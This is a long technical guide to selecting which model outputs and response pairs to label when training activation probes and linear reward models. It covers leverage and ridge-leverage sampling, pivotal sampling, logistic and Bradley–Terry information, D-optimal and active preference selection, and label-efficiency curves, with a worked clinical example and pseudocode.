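| Weight of a rare label | 50 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Summed coefficient variance | 5.05σ² | 0.60σ² | 0.20σ² |
| Average prediction variance | 0.10σ² | 0.06σ² | 0.10σ² |

In this pool, the leading formulas give each coefficient a variance of σ² divided by the expected number of draws of its kind of answer. Leverage sampling gives σ²/10 for each coefficient, or 0.20σ² in total. The square-root rule gives σ²/18.2 + σ²/1.8, or 0.60σ². But the square-root rule has the lower prediction variance when averaged over the pool, 0.06σ² against 0.10σ², because rare answers have only 1 per cent of the weight in that average.

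In this pool, leverage sampling is the same as the A-optimal rule. The square-root rule does better on average but has a 15 per cent chance of selecting no rare answers.

### Fixing the pool and choosing the activations

Every leverage score depends on every row, so the team has to fix the pool of outputs before computing any scores. If 90 more answers about the rare condition arrived later, the leverage of each rare answer would fall from 1/10 to 1/100. The pool should also resemble the outputs the probe will score in use, because the weights and guarantees apply only to the pool.

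A reasonable default layer is about two-thirds to four-fifths of the way through the model. Wu and Wei fitted a last-token probe for true and false statements on every layer of seven models from one family, and the best layer was always between 64 and 80 per cent of the depth. Using the last layer instead raised the error, measured as 1 minus the AUROC, by 0.018 to 0.085. The AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

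Trying every layer and keeping the best one requires labels and inflates the measured performance. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) shuffled the labels within pairs of examples, so that a probe should have done no better than chance, an AUROC of 0.5. Picking the best layer on validation data was enough to raise the AUROC to 0.71. A team with few labels should fix the layer in advance, or choose it using a related property that needs no human labeling.

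The same goes for how to combine tokens. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) compare the average over tokens, the maximum of each column, the last token alone, and a softmax-weighted average. They trained probes on as few as one to ten positive examples, and for their main results they fixed all settings beforehand because they had no positive examples to spare for validation.

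Wu and Wei found that the last token did best with 100 labels. With 10,000 labels, a readout that learns how much weight to give each position had an error 0.025 to 0.046 lower. Learned weights don't suit leverage sampling, because the rows can't be computed until the outputs are labeled. Taking the maximum over tokens may work better for a property that shows up in only a few of them. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) searched over layers, pooling methods and penalties, and ended up with some form of maximum for all five models.

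### Centring, scaling and near-duplicates

Centring subtracts each column's mean, and scaling divides the column by its standard deviation. Neither step needs labels, so the team can compute the means and standard deviations from the whole pool. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) points out that standardising does not change linear separability if the probe has an intercept. Plain leverage also stays the same, but principal components and ridge leverage, which most teams will need, depend on the scale of the columns.

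Scaling matters because a few columns can hold very large values. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that activations reached around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In models with such outliers, one or two directions can account for 50 to 90 per cent of the variance in the middle layers, whereas in other models it takes hundreds to account for as much. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, even after centring, a single direction held more than 90 per cent of the variance in layers 3 to 7 of Pythia-160M, compared with about 5 per cent or less in untrained copies of the model. Centring alone therefore does not solve the problem.

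*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) scales its columns because a penalty on the squared length of the coefficient vector applies equally to every coefficient, regardless of the spread of its column. It also saves the means and standard deviations with the probe. New outputs must go through the same transformation, or the probe's scores for them will be meaningless.

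Centring removes the constant part of the rows, so the team has to add an intercept, a column of ones, before computing leverage. In the worked example, the centred rows are (0.01, −0.01) for common answers and (−0.99, 0.99) for rare ones. Without an intercept, their leverages are 0.00001 and 0.099, and 99 per cent of the leverage-sampling draws would be rare answers. The intercept adds 1/1,000 to every score, which restores 1/990 and 1/10 exactly.

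Near-duplicates waste reviews when several copies of one answer enter the sample. The team should look for them by comparing text rather than activation rows, because different answers can share a row. In the example, the 990 common answers share a row, but a clinician's judgement of one may not hold for the others. If the ten rare answers were copies of one templated reply, a single review would be enough. The team could then merge them into one row that counts ten times in X'X and in the fit. The merged row's leverage is the sum of its copies' leverages, here 10 × 1/10 = 1.

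Copies also spoil tests if they are split between the training and test data. *Temporal Preference Concepts* keeps both examples in each pair on the same side of the split, because a probe could otherwise exploit their shared question text.

### More columns than labels

Plain leverage can fail to distinguish between outputs when there are thousands of columns. If a team has recorded 3,000 outputs with 3,584 columns, and no row is a linear combination of the others, every output has a leverage of 1. For this reason, El Alaoui and Mahoney (2014), in *Fast Randomized Kernel Methods With Statistical Guarantees*, call the definition "vacuous" for a square matrix.

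With 100,000 outputs the scores do differ, but they are for a least-squares fit that 500 labels cannot determine. The d log d term in the guarantee alone comes to about 29,000 labels. Plain leverage also weights all directions equally, so an output can score high just because it stands out in a direction where the activations hardly vary.

One remedy is to keep only the top principal components. These are perpendicular directions in activation space, each chosen to capture as much as possible of the pool's variance that the earlier ones leave. The team replaces the 3,584 columns with the coordinates along the top k components and computes ordinary leverage on those. Cohen, Musco and Musco warn in *Input Sparsity Time Low-Rank Approximation via Ridge Leverage Score Sampling* (2015) that such scores can change drastically when the data change slightly. If components k and k + 1 have nearly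 equal variance, a few extra outputs can swap their order and so change which one is kept.

The ridge leverage score replaces this hard cut with a gradual one:

h_i(λ) = x_i'(X'X + λI)^-1 x_i

where I is the identity matrix and λ is the penalty that ridge regression puts on the squared length of the coefficients. El Alaoui and Mahoney introduced the score to save computation. Its effect is easiest to see along the principal components. Let t_ij be the coordinate of output i along component j, and let s_j be the sum of the squares of these coordinates over the pool. Then

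h_i(λ) = Σ t_ij² / (s_j + λ), summed over the components

At λ = 0, this is plain leverage. Adding the scores over the pool gives the effective dimension:

d_eff = Σ s_j / (s_j + λ)

A component counts almost fully if s_j is far above λ, half if they are equal, and hardly at all if s_j is far below λ. *Make the most of what you have* (2025) describes the effective dimension as a continuous stand-in for the rank of a matrix. *Sharper Bounds for Regularized Data Fitting* (2016) calls the same quantity the statistical dimension.

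Suppose 20 of the 3,584 components have s_j = 100λ, 200 have s_j = λ, and the remaining 3,364 have s_j = λ/100. The effective dimension is 19.8 + 100 + 33.3, or about 153. Each of the weakest components adds only about 0.01, but together they make up about a fifth of the total.

The two remedies give different results in the worked example. If its two columns are not centred, the first principal component is the direction of the common answers. If the team keeps only that component, every rare answer scores zero and is never reviewed. With a ridge penalty of λ = 10, each common answer scores 1/1,000 and each rare answer scores 1/20. The effective dimension is 0.99 + 0.5 = 1.49, and about 6.7 of the 20 draws still go to rare answers.

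### Choosing the penalty

Teams usually choose a ridge penalty by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the probe on part of the labelled data and tests it on the rest. At the selection stage there are no labels, so the penalty has to come from the activations. Cohen, Musco and Musco set

λ = (s_(k+1) + … + s_d) / k

which is the total squared variation outside the top k components, divided by k. In the worked example with k = 1, this gives the λ = 10 used above.

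The rule keeps the effective dimension at or below 2k, because the top k components add at most k and the others add at most the sum of their s_j/λ, which is also k. The team can therefore choose k to suit its budget. With 500 reviews and k = 50, there are at least five labels for each effective direction. The team could also set a target for the effective dimension and search for the matching λ. This works because the effective dimension always rises as the penalty falls, as *Recursive Sampling for the Nyström Method* (2016) notes.

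A larger penalty λ reduces the number of labels needed but allows more error. In the constrained setting of Gajjar and colleagues, where the coefficients lie in a ball of radius R, the squared error can exceed the usual guarantee by a term of order λR². A heavy penalty therefore does the most harm when a good probe needs large coefficients.

Penalties from other applications can be far too small for this purpose. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses ridge leverage to pick varied training documents, with the penalty set to a hundredth of the average variance per direction. If all directions varied equally, the effective dimension would be 99 per cent of the number of columns. Such a small penalty suits finding anything not yet covered in a huge corpus, but a team with 500 reviews can't cover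 3,500 directions. The method also takes the highest-scoring documents in each round instead of drawing at random, so it has no selection probabilities to compute weights from.

### Directions that compression can lose

Principal components and ridge leverage both assume that low-variance directions matter little. Neither method uses labels, so neither can detect whether the property clinicians judge lies in one of those directions.

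The evidence on this risk is mixed. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) measured how much of the variance lies along the direction that separates true from false statements. It was 14 and 17 per cent for two factual tasks, but only 0.5 to 1 per cent for three arithmetic tasks. In *H-Probes* (2026), which looks for tree structures in activations, 10 components captured about 90 per cent of the variance in most layers. The probes still improved substantially when the number of components rose from 10 to 50, so a threshold of 90 per cent of the variance would have discarded useful signal.

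*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) compared the 128 highest-variance directions in Mistral with the 128 that best predict a later layer's activations, and found an overlap of only 4 per cent. That result concerns what the model later uses, which may differ from what a clinician would notice.

By contrast, *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) kept 64 components and found almost no loss. It tested a probe that takes the difference between the average activations of two classes. Such a probe makes little use of low-variance directions, whereas least squares can put large coefficients on them. The result is therefore weak evidence that 64 components are enough for a least-squares probe.

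In the arithmetic case, a direction with 0.5 per cent of the variance is still well above the average of 0.03 per cent across 3,584 columns. Keeping only the top 10 components could easily lose it, but keeping 100 or using a moderate ridge penalty might not. However, the direction could also be spread thinly over hundreds of components.

A team can check whether compression hurts the probe without using any clinician reviews. It can take a related property that has automatic labels, train one probe on all the columns and another on the compressed ones, and compare the two. If compression hurts, the team can keep more components or add the full-column probe's score as an extra column with no penalty. The check is reliable only to the extent that the automatic labels resemble clinicians' judgments.

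Cohen-Addad, Kunapuli and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning with Low-Rank Structure for Data Selection*, propose a different safeguard. They build a low-rank summary of the data and sample rows according to what the summary leaves out. Their guarantee covers the average loss over the dataset, not the fitted coefficients. They tested the method on tabular data and on fine-tuning an 8B language model, so it is unclear how much it would help a probe.

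### Drawing without replacement

The variances in the first table are calculated as if each repeated draw gave a new label, which is wrong when a kind has only ten members. Under leverage sampling, 20 independent draws include only 6.4 different rare answers on average, because some repeat. Reusing a label adds no information, so the variance of the rare coefficient is nearly 0.2σ² instead of 0.1σ².

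Drawing without replacement avoids this. As in *Improved Active Learning via Dependent Leverage Score Sampling*, each output gets an inclusion probability

p_i = min(1, c·h_i)

with c chosen so that the probabilities add up to the budget. In the worked example c is 10. Every rare answer has p_i = 10 × 1/10 = 1, and every common answer has p_i = 10/990 = 1/99. The team reviews all ten rare answers and, on average, ten common ones. Pivotal sampling makes it exactly ten, and the summed coefficient variance is then the promised 0.20σ².

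The selection already includes every rare answer in the pool, so no selection rule could estimate the rare coefficient more precisely with one review per answer. If the budget rose from 20 to 30, the formula would assign all ten extra reviews to common answers.

Pivotal sampling also removes the main drawback of the square-root rule in this example, the 15 per cent risk of selecting no rare answers. Under that rule, each rare answer has an inclusion probability of 0.18. When pivotal sampling sorts the pool into a tree of similar outputs, at least seven of the ten rare answers end up in a branch of their own. Their probabilities add up to at least 1.28, and the method always selects at least one output from a branch whose total is above 1.

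### Review, fit and test

The reviewers should see the outputs in random order, without leverage scores or any sign of why an output is in the sample. A clinician who knows that an answer is an outlier may read it more harshly. If the clinicians stop after 15 of the 20 reviews, the random order makes those 15 a random subset of the sample, so the team can multiply every inclusion probability by 0.75. The team should store the inclusion probabilities and the random seed before the first label arrives, because nobody can reconstruct the weights without them.

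The fit then minimizes

Σ (y_i − b − x_i'β)² / p_i + λ‖β‖²

over the reviewed outputs, where b is the intercept. In the worked example a common label has a weight of 99 and a rare label has a weight of 1. The weights don't affect the two coefficients if there is no penalty, since each coefficient is an average over answers of one kind. They do matter for anything that mixes the kinds. If the clinicians find 1 of the 10 common answers and 6 of the 10 rare ones unsafe, the plain average suggests that 35 per cent of the pool is unsafe. The weighted average is (99 × 1 + 1 × 6)/1,000, or 10.5 per cent.

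The weights add up to roughly the pool size, n, so the penalty λ has the same scale in the fit as in the selection. Some software rescales the weights to add up to the number of labels, m. The team then has to multiply λ by m/n, or the penalty will be far too strong.

Once the team has labels, it can choose the fitting penalty by weighted cross-validation. If that penalty is much smaller than the one used for selection, the probe is relying on directions that the sample may not cover well.

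*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) notes that a probe with 8,192 inputs and 100 examples fits its training labels perfectly whether or not there is any signal, so this fit can't be used to judge the probe's quality. The paper therefore chooses the penalty by cross-validation within each training portion, so that no setting depends on the data used for scoring. It also repeats the whole procedure 200 times with shuffled labels to estimate the score expected by chance.

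The team needs to run the final test on outputs drawn uniformly from the pool, separately from the training sample, so that the unweighted error rate on them estimates the error rate for the pool. Reviewing these outputs uses part of the same budget. With 100 test outputs and a true error rate of 10 per cent, the standard error is 3 percentage points. In the worked example, a test set of 20 outputs would have only an 18 per cent chance of including a rare answer, so the team should not take a good overall result as evidence that the probe works on rare answers.

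### Pseudocode and computing cost

The pseudocode below covers the steps from scaling to fitting. It uses ridge leverage with the label-free penalty and assumes the team has already fixed the pool, dropped constant columns and removed duplicates.

```
input: activations A (n rows, d columns), budget m, number of directions k

Z    = (A - column means) / column standard deviations
s, V = eigenvalues and eigenvectors of Z'Z, largest first
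λ    = (s[k+1] + ... + s[d]) / k
T    = Z V
for each output i:
    h[i] = 1/n + sum over j of T[i,j]^2 / (s[j] + λ)
find c such that the sum over i of min(1, c*h[i]) equals m
p[i] = min(1, c*h[i])
S    = pivotal sample of m outputs with inclusion probabilities p
save the means, standard deviations, λ, p, S and the random seed
collect the labels y[i] for the outputs in S
choose b and β to minimize
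    sum over S of (y[i] - b - z[i]'β)^2 / p[i]  +  λ * (squared length of β)
```

The 1/n term comes from the intercept, which is not penalized. For the square-root rule, the team replaces h[i] with its square root when computing c and p. To keep only the top components, the team drops the other columns of T and sets λ to zero in both the scores and the fit.

For 100,000 outputs and 3,584 columns, the activations take up 1.4 gigabytes in single precision, and building Z'Z takes about 1.3 trillion operations, which a laptop can do in minutes at most. Ma, Huang and colleagues factor Z'Z into a triangular matrix and its transpose (a Cholesky decomposition) and solve one triangular system for each output, which is faster and more numerically stable than computing an inverse.

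A pool of 100 million outputs would take up 1.4 terabytes, more than most machines can hold in memory. The team can avoid loading it all at once by adding up Z'Z in batches, keeping only the resulting 3,584-by-3,584 matrix, and computing the scores in another pass over the data.

If even that is too slow, *Fast approximation of matrix coherence and statistical leverage* (2011) gives a randomized method for approximating all plain leverage scores in about nd log n/ε² operations, where ε is the relative error allowed in each score. For ridge leverage, Cohen, Musco and Musco show that the team can score outputs against a large uniform subsample of the pool. At a fixed penalty, adding outputs to a pool never raises the ridge score of an output already in it. Scores computed from the subsample may therefore be too high but not too low, so unusual outputs aren't missed.

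## Logistic probes and reward models trained on comparisons

With least squares, a team can compute every leverage score before anyone labels an output. For a logistic probe or a reward model trained on comparisons, the value of a label also depends on the coefficients the team is trying to estimate.

### Why yes-or-no labels complicate the choice

A logistic probe turns the score x_i'β into a probability. If label 1 means that a clinician judges output i unsafe, the probability of that label is

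p_i = 1 / (1 + e^(−x_i'β))

The team fits β by maximum likelihood, which means finding the coefficients under which the observed labels are most probable. The Fisher information measures how much the team can expect a set of labels to tell it about β. The log-likelihood of one label is y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i), and its gradient with respect to β is (y_i − p_i)x_i. The covariance of this gradient is output i's share of the information. Since a yes-or-no label has variance p_i(1 − p_i), the total over the labelled outputs is

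M = Σ p_i(1 − p_i) x_i x_i'

With enough labels, the covariance of the fitted coefficients is close to M^-1.

For least squares with equal noise, the information matrix is Σ x_i x_i'/σ², which does not contain β. In logistic regression, the matrix is Σ p_i(1 − p_i) x_i x_i'. The factor p_i(1 − p_i) is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.9 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. For rows of equal length, a label at p = 0.99 therefore carries about a twenty-fifth of the information of a label at p = 0.5. But p_i depends on β, so the team can't tell which answers are borderline until it has some labels.

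One option is to fit least squares to the 0/1 labels. The worst-case guarantee for leverage sampling still applies, because it holds for any labels, but the predicted scores can fall below 0 or rise above 1.

### A pilot sample, then the main selection

The usual remedy is to label a small pilot sample, drawn uniformly, and fit rough coefficients to it. The team then uses those coefficients to estimate p_i for the whole pool and to set the selection probabilities for the remaining labels.

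The best probabilities follow from the same calculation as for least squares. If the team draws m outputs with probabilities π_i and uses inverse-probability weights, the leading covariance of the coefficients is

(1/m) M^-1 [Σ p_i(1 − p_i) x_i x_i' / π_i] M^-1

where the sums, including the one in M, now run over the pool. The summed variance is smallest when π_i is proportional to

√(p_i(1 − p_i)) · ‖M^-1 x_i‖

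This is the A-optimal rule of Zhang and colleagues, and it needs no labels beyond the pilot. An earlier rule in *Optimal Subsampling for Large Sample Logistic Regression* (Wang, Zhu and Ma, 2017) uses |y_i − p_i| in place of the square root, so it works only when the whole pool is already labeled.

If the pilot fit gives an answer a 2 per cent chance of being unsafe, the first factor in Wang, Zhu and Ma's rule is 0.02 when the label is "safe" and 0.98 when it is "unsafe", so the rule favours answers that the probe gets wrong. A team that has not seen the label can only use the root mean square of the two values, weighted by their probabilities, which is √(0.02 × 0.98), or 0.14. A borderline answer has a factor of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues found that doing without the labels reduced accuracy only slightly in most of their logistic simulations.

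Wang, Zhu and Ma also propose a faster variant that replaces ‖M^-1 x_i‖ with ‖x_i‖, which reduces the work from about nd² operations to nd. The saving is too small to matter for a pool of 100,000 outputs and 100 columns.

The pilot's size is harder to choose. Wang, Zhu and Ma's proof that their two-step method is optimal requires the pilot to grow more slowly than the square root of the main sample size. With 400 main labels the square root is 20, and 20 labels are too few to estimate 100 coefficients, so the theorem doesn't help at this scale. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a pilot about as large as the number of columns can be enough, but their tests used 500 pilot labels, the medical team's entire budget, for 20 to 100 columns.

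Maximum likelihood has no finite solution when a linear function separates the 1s from the 0s perfectly, and the estimated probabilities approach 0 or 1. Such a function always exists for a pilot of 100 labels with 100 columns if the rows are linearly independent. The team therefore needs a ridge penalty or fewer columns for the pilot fit. If 2 per cent of answers are unsafe, a uniform pilot of 100 also has a 13 per cent chance of containing no unsafe answers. Wang, Zhu and Ma can balance their pilot between 0s and 1s only because they already have the labels.

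The main harm from a poor pilot fit is wasted labels, because with inverse-probability weights the final fit still converges to the right coefficients as labels accumulate. Mixing in uniform draws is still wise, so that an unsafe answer to which the pilot fit wrongly assigns p = 0.001 has a reasonable chance of review.

Wang, Zhu and Ma include the pilot labels in the final fit, whereas Zhang and colleagues use them only to set the sampling probabilities. With a pilot of 100 and a budget of 500, leaving them out excludes a fifth of the labels from the final fit.

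### A comparison as a single row

Suppose a rater compares two responses, a and b, with feature vectors f_a and f_b and rewards f_a'β and f_b'β. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a rater prefers a as

e^(f_a'β) / (e^(f_a'β) + e^(f_b'β)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(f_a − f_b)'β))

The right-hand side is a logistic model with the single row z = f_a − f_b, so fitting a linear reward model is logistic regression on feature differences, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. One comparison contributes p(1 − p)zz' to the Fisher information, where p is the probability above.

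Adding a constant to every reward leaves all the probabilities the same, so comparisons provide information only about differences in reward. Each row of the design matrix is the difference between two responses' features. If both responses answer the same prompt, a column that describes only the prompt is zero in every row. Comparisons cannot determine its coefficient, so the team should drop the column before computing leverage.

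The team should also leave out the intercept and should not centre the differences. Swapping the two responses turns z into −z and reverses the label but leaves zz' unchanged. Centring would make a comparison's leverage depend on which response came first. An intercept would represent a preference for the first response, which the team can address by showing the responses in random order.

The pool of comparisons can be much larger than the pool of outputs. Ten responses to a prompt form 45 pairs, so 500 prompts yield 5,000 outputs and 22,500 possible comparisons. Many of these comparisons are redundant, because the 45 difference vectors for one prompt span at most nine dimensions.

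### Diverse pairs and close calls

A comparison carries a lot of information if z is long and p is close to 0.5. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare a poor choice of pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, where the result is so predictable that it reveals little about either player. A long z and a p close to 0.5 conflict because responses that differ more also tend to differ more in quality.

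Suppose a reward model has two features, accuracy and length. The true coefficients, which the team does not know, are 1 for accuracy and 0 for length. The last two columns of the table show how much information one label provides about each coefficient.

| Pair of responses | Difference in accuracy, length | Chance that the first wins | p(1 − p) | Information: accuracy | Information: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
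| Nearly identical | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.248 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Equally accurate, one longer | 0, 3 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0 | 2.25 |
| One more accurate | 2.4, 0 | 0.92 | 0.076 | 0.44 | 0 |
| One far more accurate | 6, 0 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.09 | 0 |

The first two pairs are both close calls, but the pair with nearly identical responses provides almost no information. Information about the accuracy coefficient rises with the difference between the responses, peaks at a difference of 2.4, and then falls. At that peak, the better response wins 92 per cent of the time.

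With a budget of two labels, choosing the pair that differs in length and the pair at the peak gives the information matrix its largest determinant, 0.99. Entropy sampling, which picks the pairs with p closest to 0.5, chooses the two close calls and reaches only 0.02. A D-optimal design that ignores p(1 − p) chooses the two longest differences and reaches 0.20.

Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, deliberately ignore p(1 − p) so that they can choose every pair before any label arrives. They compute an approximately optimal split of the budget over all candidate pairs, then request labels in those proportions, repeating pairs if necessary. Their guarantee covers the worst case over all linear rewards and does not assume that the prompts or responses are a random sample. It assumes that the feature vectors and the coefficient vector have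 length at most 1, so the reward difference is at most 2 and p(1 − p) varies by a factor of at most 2.4. Ignoring p(1 − p) does limited damage under that assumption, but the loss can be much greater when reward differences are as large as 6.

### D-optimal selection on the last layer

Shen and colleagues keep p(1 − p) and work in rounds. Their reward model is a small neural network on top of a language model's embeddings. The network as a whole is not linear, but its last layer is, so they use the inputs to that layer as the features. In each round, the current model supplies the features and an estimate p̂_i for every candidate pair. The method then looks for the batch S that maximizes

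det Σ p̂_i(1 − p̂_i) z_i z_i', summed over S

After the raters have labelled the batch, Shen and colleagues retrain the whole network. This changes the features, so they recompute them at the start of the next round. If a batch has fewer pairs than features, the determinant is zero whichever pairs are chosen. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix solves this. A "past-aware" version adds the information from earlier batches, so that new pairs complement the old ones.

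As with least squares, finding the best batch exactly is infeasible. The shortcut is to give each candidate a weight w_i, start with every weight at 1, and ask how fast the determinant would change if one weight changed. The method then takes the pairs with the largest gradients. For the logarithm of the determinant, the gradient is

p̂_i(1 − p̂_i) z_i'M^-1 z_i

where M is the information matrix of all the candidates. The gradient of the determinant itself is this number times det M, so the ranking is the same. The expression is simply the leverage score of row i after multiplying every row by the square root of its p̂(1 − p̂). In the example, the four scores are 0.02, 1.00, 0.82 and 0.17, and the shortcut picks the right two pairs.

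The shortcut therefore has the same weakness as ranking by leverage, which can fill a batch with rows that resemble one another. Shen and colleagues mention drawing pairs at random in proportion to the gradients, which amounts to leverage sampling on the reweighted rows. Another solution is to add pairs one at a time. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the identity

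det(H + v zz') = det(H) · (1 + v z'H^-1 z)

where H is the information collected so far and v is p̂(1 − p̂) for the new pair. Once a pair is in H, a near-copy of it scores low. If the team holds the estimates p̂ fixed, it can update H without waiting for labels and build a whole batch this way.

One reason to prefer D-optimality to A-optimality is that rescaling or mixing the features doesn't change which batch is best. The features inside a neural network have no natural scale, so a criterion that depends on their scale is hard to justify. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to the information matrix M gives up some of this advantage. Shen and colleagues give a weaker reason, which is that computing the determinant does not require inverting M. This matters little once they use the gradient shortcut, which contains M^-1. Liu, Shi and Sun argue that D-optimality spreads information over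 all directions, and that a poorly measured direction can put responses in the wrong order, but A-optimality puts even more emphasis on such directions. If λ is the information in one direction, a small increase in λ improves the log-determinant in proportion to 1/λ and the summed variance in proportion to 1/λ².

The approach depends on features that already capture what raters care about. In the first rounds, a network trained on few comparisons may not have learned such features.

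### Pairs with a clear winner

D-optimal designs are meant to make coefficient estimates precise. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that this is the wrong goal if the reward model only has to predict which response people prefer. Suppose the estimated reward difference is 3 ± 2 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.8 for another. The first interval runs from 1 to 5, so the winner is already clear, whereas the second runs from −0.6 to 1 and includes zero, so either response could be the winner. A rule that shrinks the widest interval would still label the first pair next.

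Their objective takes the position of the interval into account. Let λ_i be the share of the labels that goes to pair i, and let M(λ) = Σ λ_i p_i(1 − p_i) z_i z_i'. They choose the shares that minimize

the maximum over all pairs of √(z_i'M(λ)^-1 z_i) / |z_i'β|

The numerator is proportional to the standard error of the estimated reward difference, and the denominator is the size of the true difference. G-optimality minimizes the largest prediction variance and does not divide by the true difference. The width of a pair's confidence interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, and the winner is clear once the half-width is smaller than the true difference. The number of labels needed for the hardest pair therefore grows with the square of the ratio.

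Since β is unknown, Zhao and Jun start with a warm-up sample and proceed in rounds. After each round, they drop the pairs whose estimated difference exceeds a threshold, halve the threshold, and recompute the shares for the remaining pairs. They prove that the main term in the number of labels matches the minimum for any method, up to logarithms and a factor that depends on the largest reward difference. That factor is about 1.2 when the largest difference is 2 and about 51 when it is 6. The constants are too large for practical use. By the stated formula, the warm-up alone would take more than 13 million labels with 100 features.

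Zhao and Jun's second method is one that a team could run. It always queries the pair with the largest value of

u_i − |z_i'β̂|

where u_i is the half-width of the interval and z_i'β̂ is the estimated difference. This is the amount by which the interval must shrink before it excludes zero. It is 2 − 3 = −1 for the first pair above and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for the second, so the second pair gets the label. The choice of confidence level matters here. With very wide intervals the rule behaves like one based on width alone, and with very narrow ones it behaves like entropy sampling.

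The greedy rule can need far fewer labels than a rule based on width. Suppose there are d pairs, each measuring one coefficient, and every coefficient is 1 except the last, which is a small number ε. The number of labels needed to determine a coefficient's sign is proportional to one over its square, so it is constant for the first d − 1 pairs and grows as 1/ε² for the last. A rule based on width distributes labels almost evenly, so every pair receives about 1/ε² labels, for a total on the order of d/ε². The greedy rule stops querying a pair once its sign is clear, so it needs only about d + 1/ε² labels. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

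The example is favourable because it has only one hard pair; if every coefficient were ε, both rules would need about d/ε² labels. It also assumes that near-ties are worth resolving. Zhao and Jun want every pair in the right order, because a reward model should do more than identify the best response. Scheid and colleagues instead measure the reward lost by choosing the wrong response, so a mistake on a near-tie loses only ε of reward. A team that wants to catch unsafe answers has little reason to collect a hundred labels to learn which of two safe answers is slightly better.

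### When earlier labels decide what to label next

Collecting votes on a pair until the winner looks clear can bias the estimate of how often raters prefer each response. Suppose each rater is equally likely to prefer either response. The team asks one rater and stops if the vote goes to the first response. Otherwise it asks a second rater. The first response ends up with all the votes half the time, one vote out of two a quarter of the time, and no votes a quarter of the time. Its average share is 62.5 per cent, although the true figure is 50 per cent.

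The confidence bound that Zhao and Jun use assumes a fixed design, meaning that once the rows are known, the choice of the other rows must give no further information about a label. The vote-counting example violates this assumption because a list with only one query shows that the vote went to the first response. The greedy rule also violates it, so the bound doesn't cover the model that the rule produces.

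Zhao and Jun's round-based algorithm fixes this problem by collecting new labels after the main rounds. It keeps a list of every pair queried in those rounds, including repeats, then sends the whole list out again and fits the final model to the new labels only. The new labels had no influence on the list, so the bound applies. In the voting example, the new votes would average 50 per cent whether the list contained one query or two. This method needs twice as many labels as the main rounds alone, and it works only if the second set of labels is independent of the first, which would not be the case if raters remembered their earlier verdicts and repeated them.

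A team with one pilot and one main sample can get the same protection more easily by fitting the final model to the main sample alone, because the outputs in that sample were chosen using the pilot labels and not their own. This favors setting the pilot aside, as Zhang and colleagues do, when valid intervals matter more than the extra fifth of the labels.

Some bounds allow for adaptive selection, including one that Liu, Shi and Sun prove for their D-optimal method. They also show that the usual covariance formula becomes correct as the number of labels grows. But their bound covers all the coefficients at once, so for a single pair it gives an interval wider than the fixed-design one by a factor of about √d, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 100 features, the interval is about ten times wider, and making it ten times narrower takes a hundred times as many labels. Labelling the list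 twice only doubles the number of labels. A team that only needs the overall error rate can avoid the issue by using its separate random test sample.

### Choosing the rater as well as the pair

Raters differ in reliability, and the same rater may be reliable on cardiology but not on dermatology. Liu, Shi and Sun's dual method therefore chooses the comparison and the rater together. It gives each rater a reliability c for each type of question and models the probability p of preferring the first response as 1/(1 + e^(−c z'β)). A label then adds c² p(1 − p)zz' to the information matrix, and the method picks the comparison and rater that increase the determinant most.

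The most reliable rater is not always the most informative. When the reward difference between two responses is 3, a rater with reliability c = 1 provides about 4.6 times as much information as one with c = 2. The more reliable rater almost always picks the better response, which reveals the order but not the size of the gap, while the other rater's occasional mistakes help to measure it. When the difference is 0.5, the more reliable rater provides 3.3 times as much information as the other.

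The result depends on mistakes becoming rarer as the gap grows, in the way the model assumes. A clinician who doesn't know about a dangerous drug interaction may miss it every time, however large the gap. The theory also treats each rater's reliability as known, but in practice the team has to estimate it from past labels.

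## How many labels selection saves in published tests

A selection rule can save labels only while extra labels still improve the probe. Learning curves, which plot a probe's error against its number of labels, show when extra labels help and how much a given number of them lowers the error.

### How much there is to save

Wu and Wei measured learning curves for 20 models from five families. They built six datasets, on truth, sycophancy, policy violations, harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injection, and trained probes on between 32 and a million labels. Error is again 1 minus the AUROC, or 0.5 for guessing. For their all-layer probe on true and false statements, the curves of seven Qwen2.5 models roughly follow one formula:

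error = floor + (0.5 − floor) · 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N)

D is the number of labels and N is the model's size in billions of parameters. The floor is the error that would remain with unlimited labels, and it equals 0.15·N^(−0.22). For the 72-billion-parameter model, the floor is about 0.059. To reach an error of 0.10, the probe's error must fall 90.6 per cent of the way from 0.5 to the floor, which takes about 3,900 labels. For the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the floor is about 0.17, so the probe can't reach an error of 0.10 with any number of labels.

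The formula is approximate for each of the seven models because it uses one constant for all of them. The earlier figures of 8,200 and 240 labels for half of the attainable gain come from separate fits to the smallest and largest models, whereas the shared constant gives about 4,800 and 400. With the largest model's own fit, reaching an error of 0.10 takes about 2,300 labels instead of 3,900. The constant also varies between model families, from 400 for Qwen3.5 to 3,400 for Qwen2.5, so two models of equal size can differ more than eightfold in the labels they need for half the gain. None of the tests below reports a saving that large from selection.

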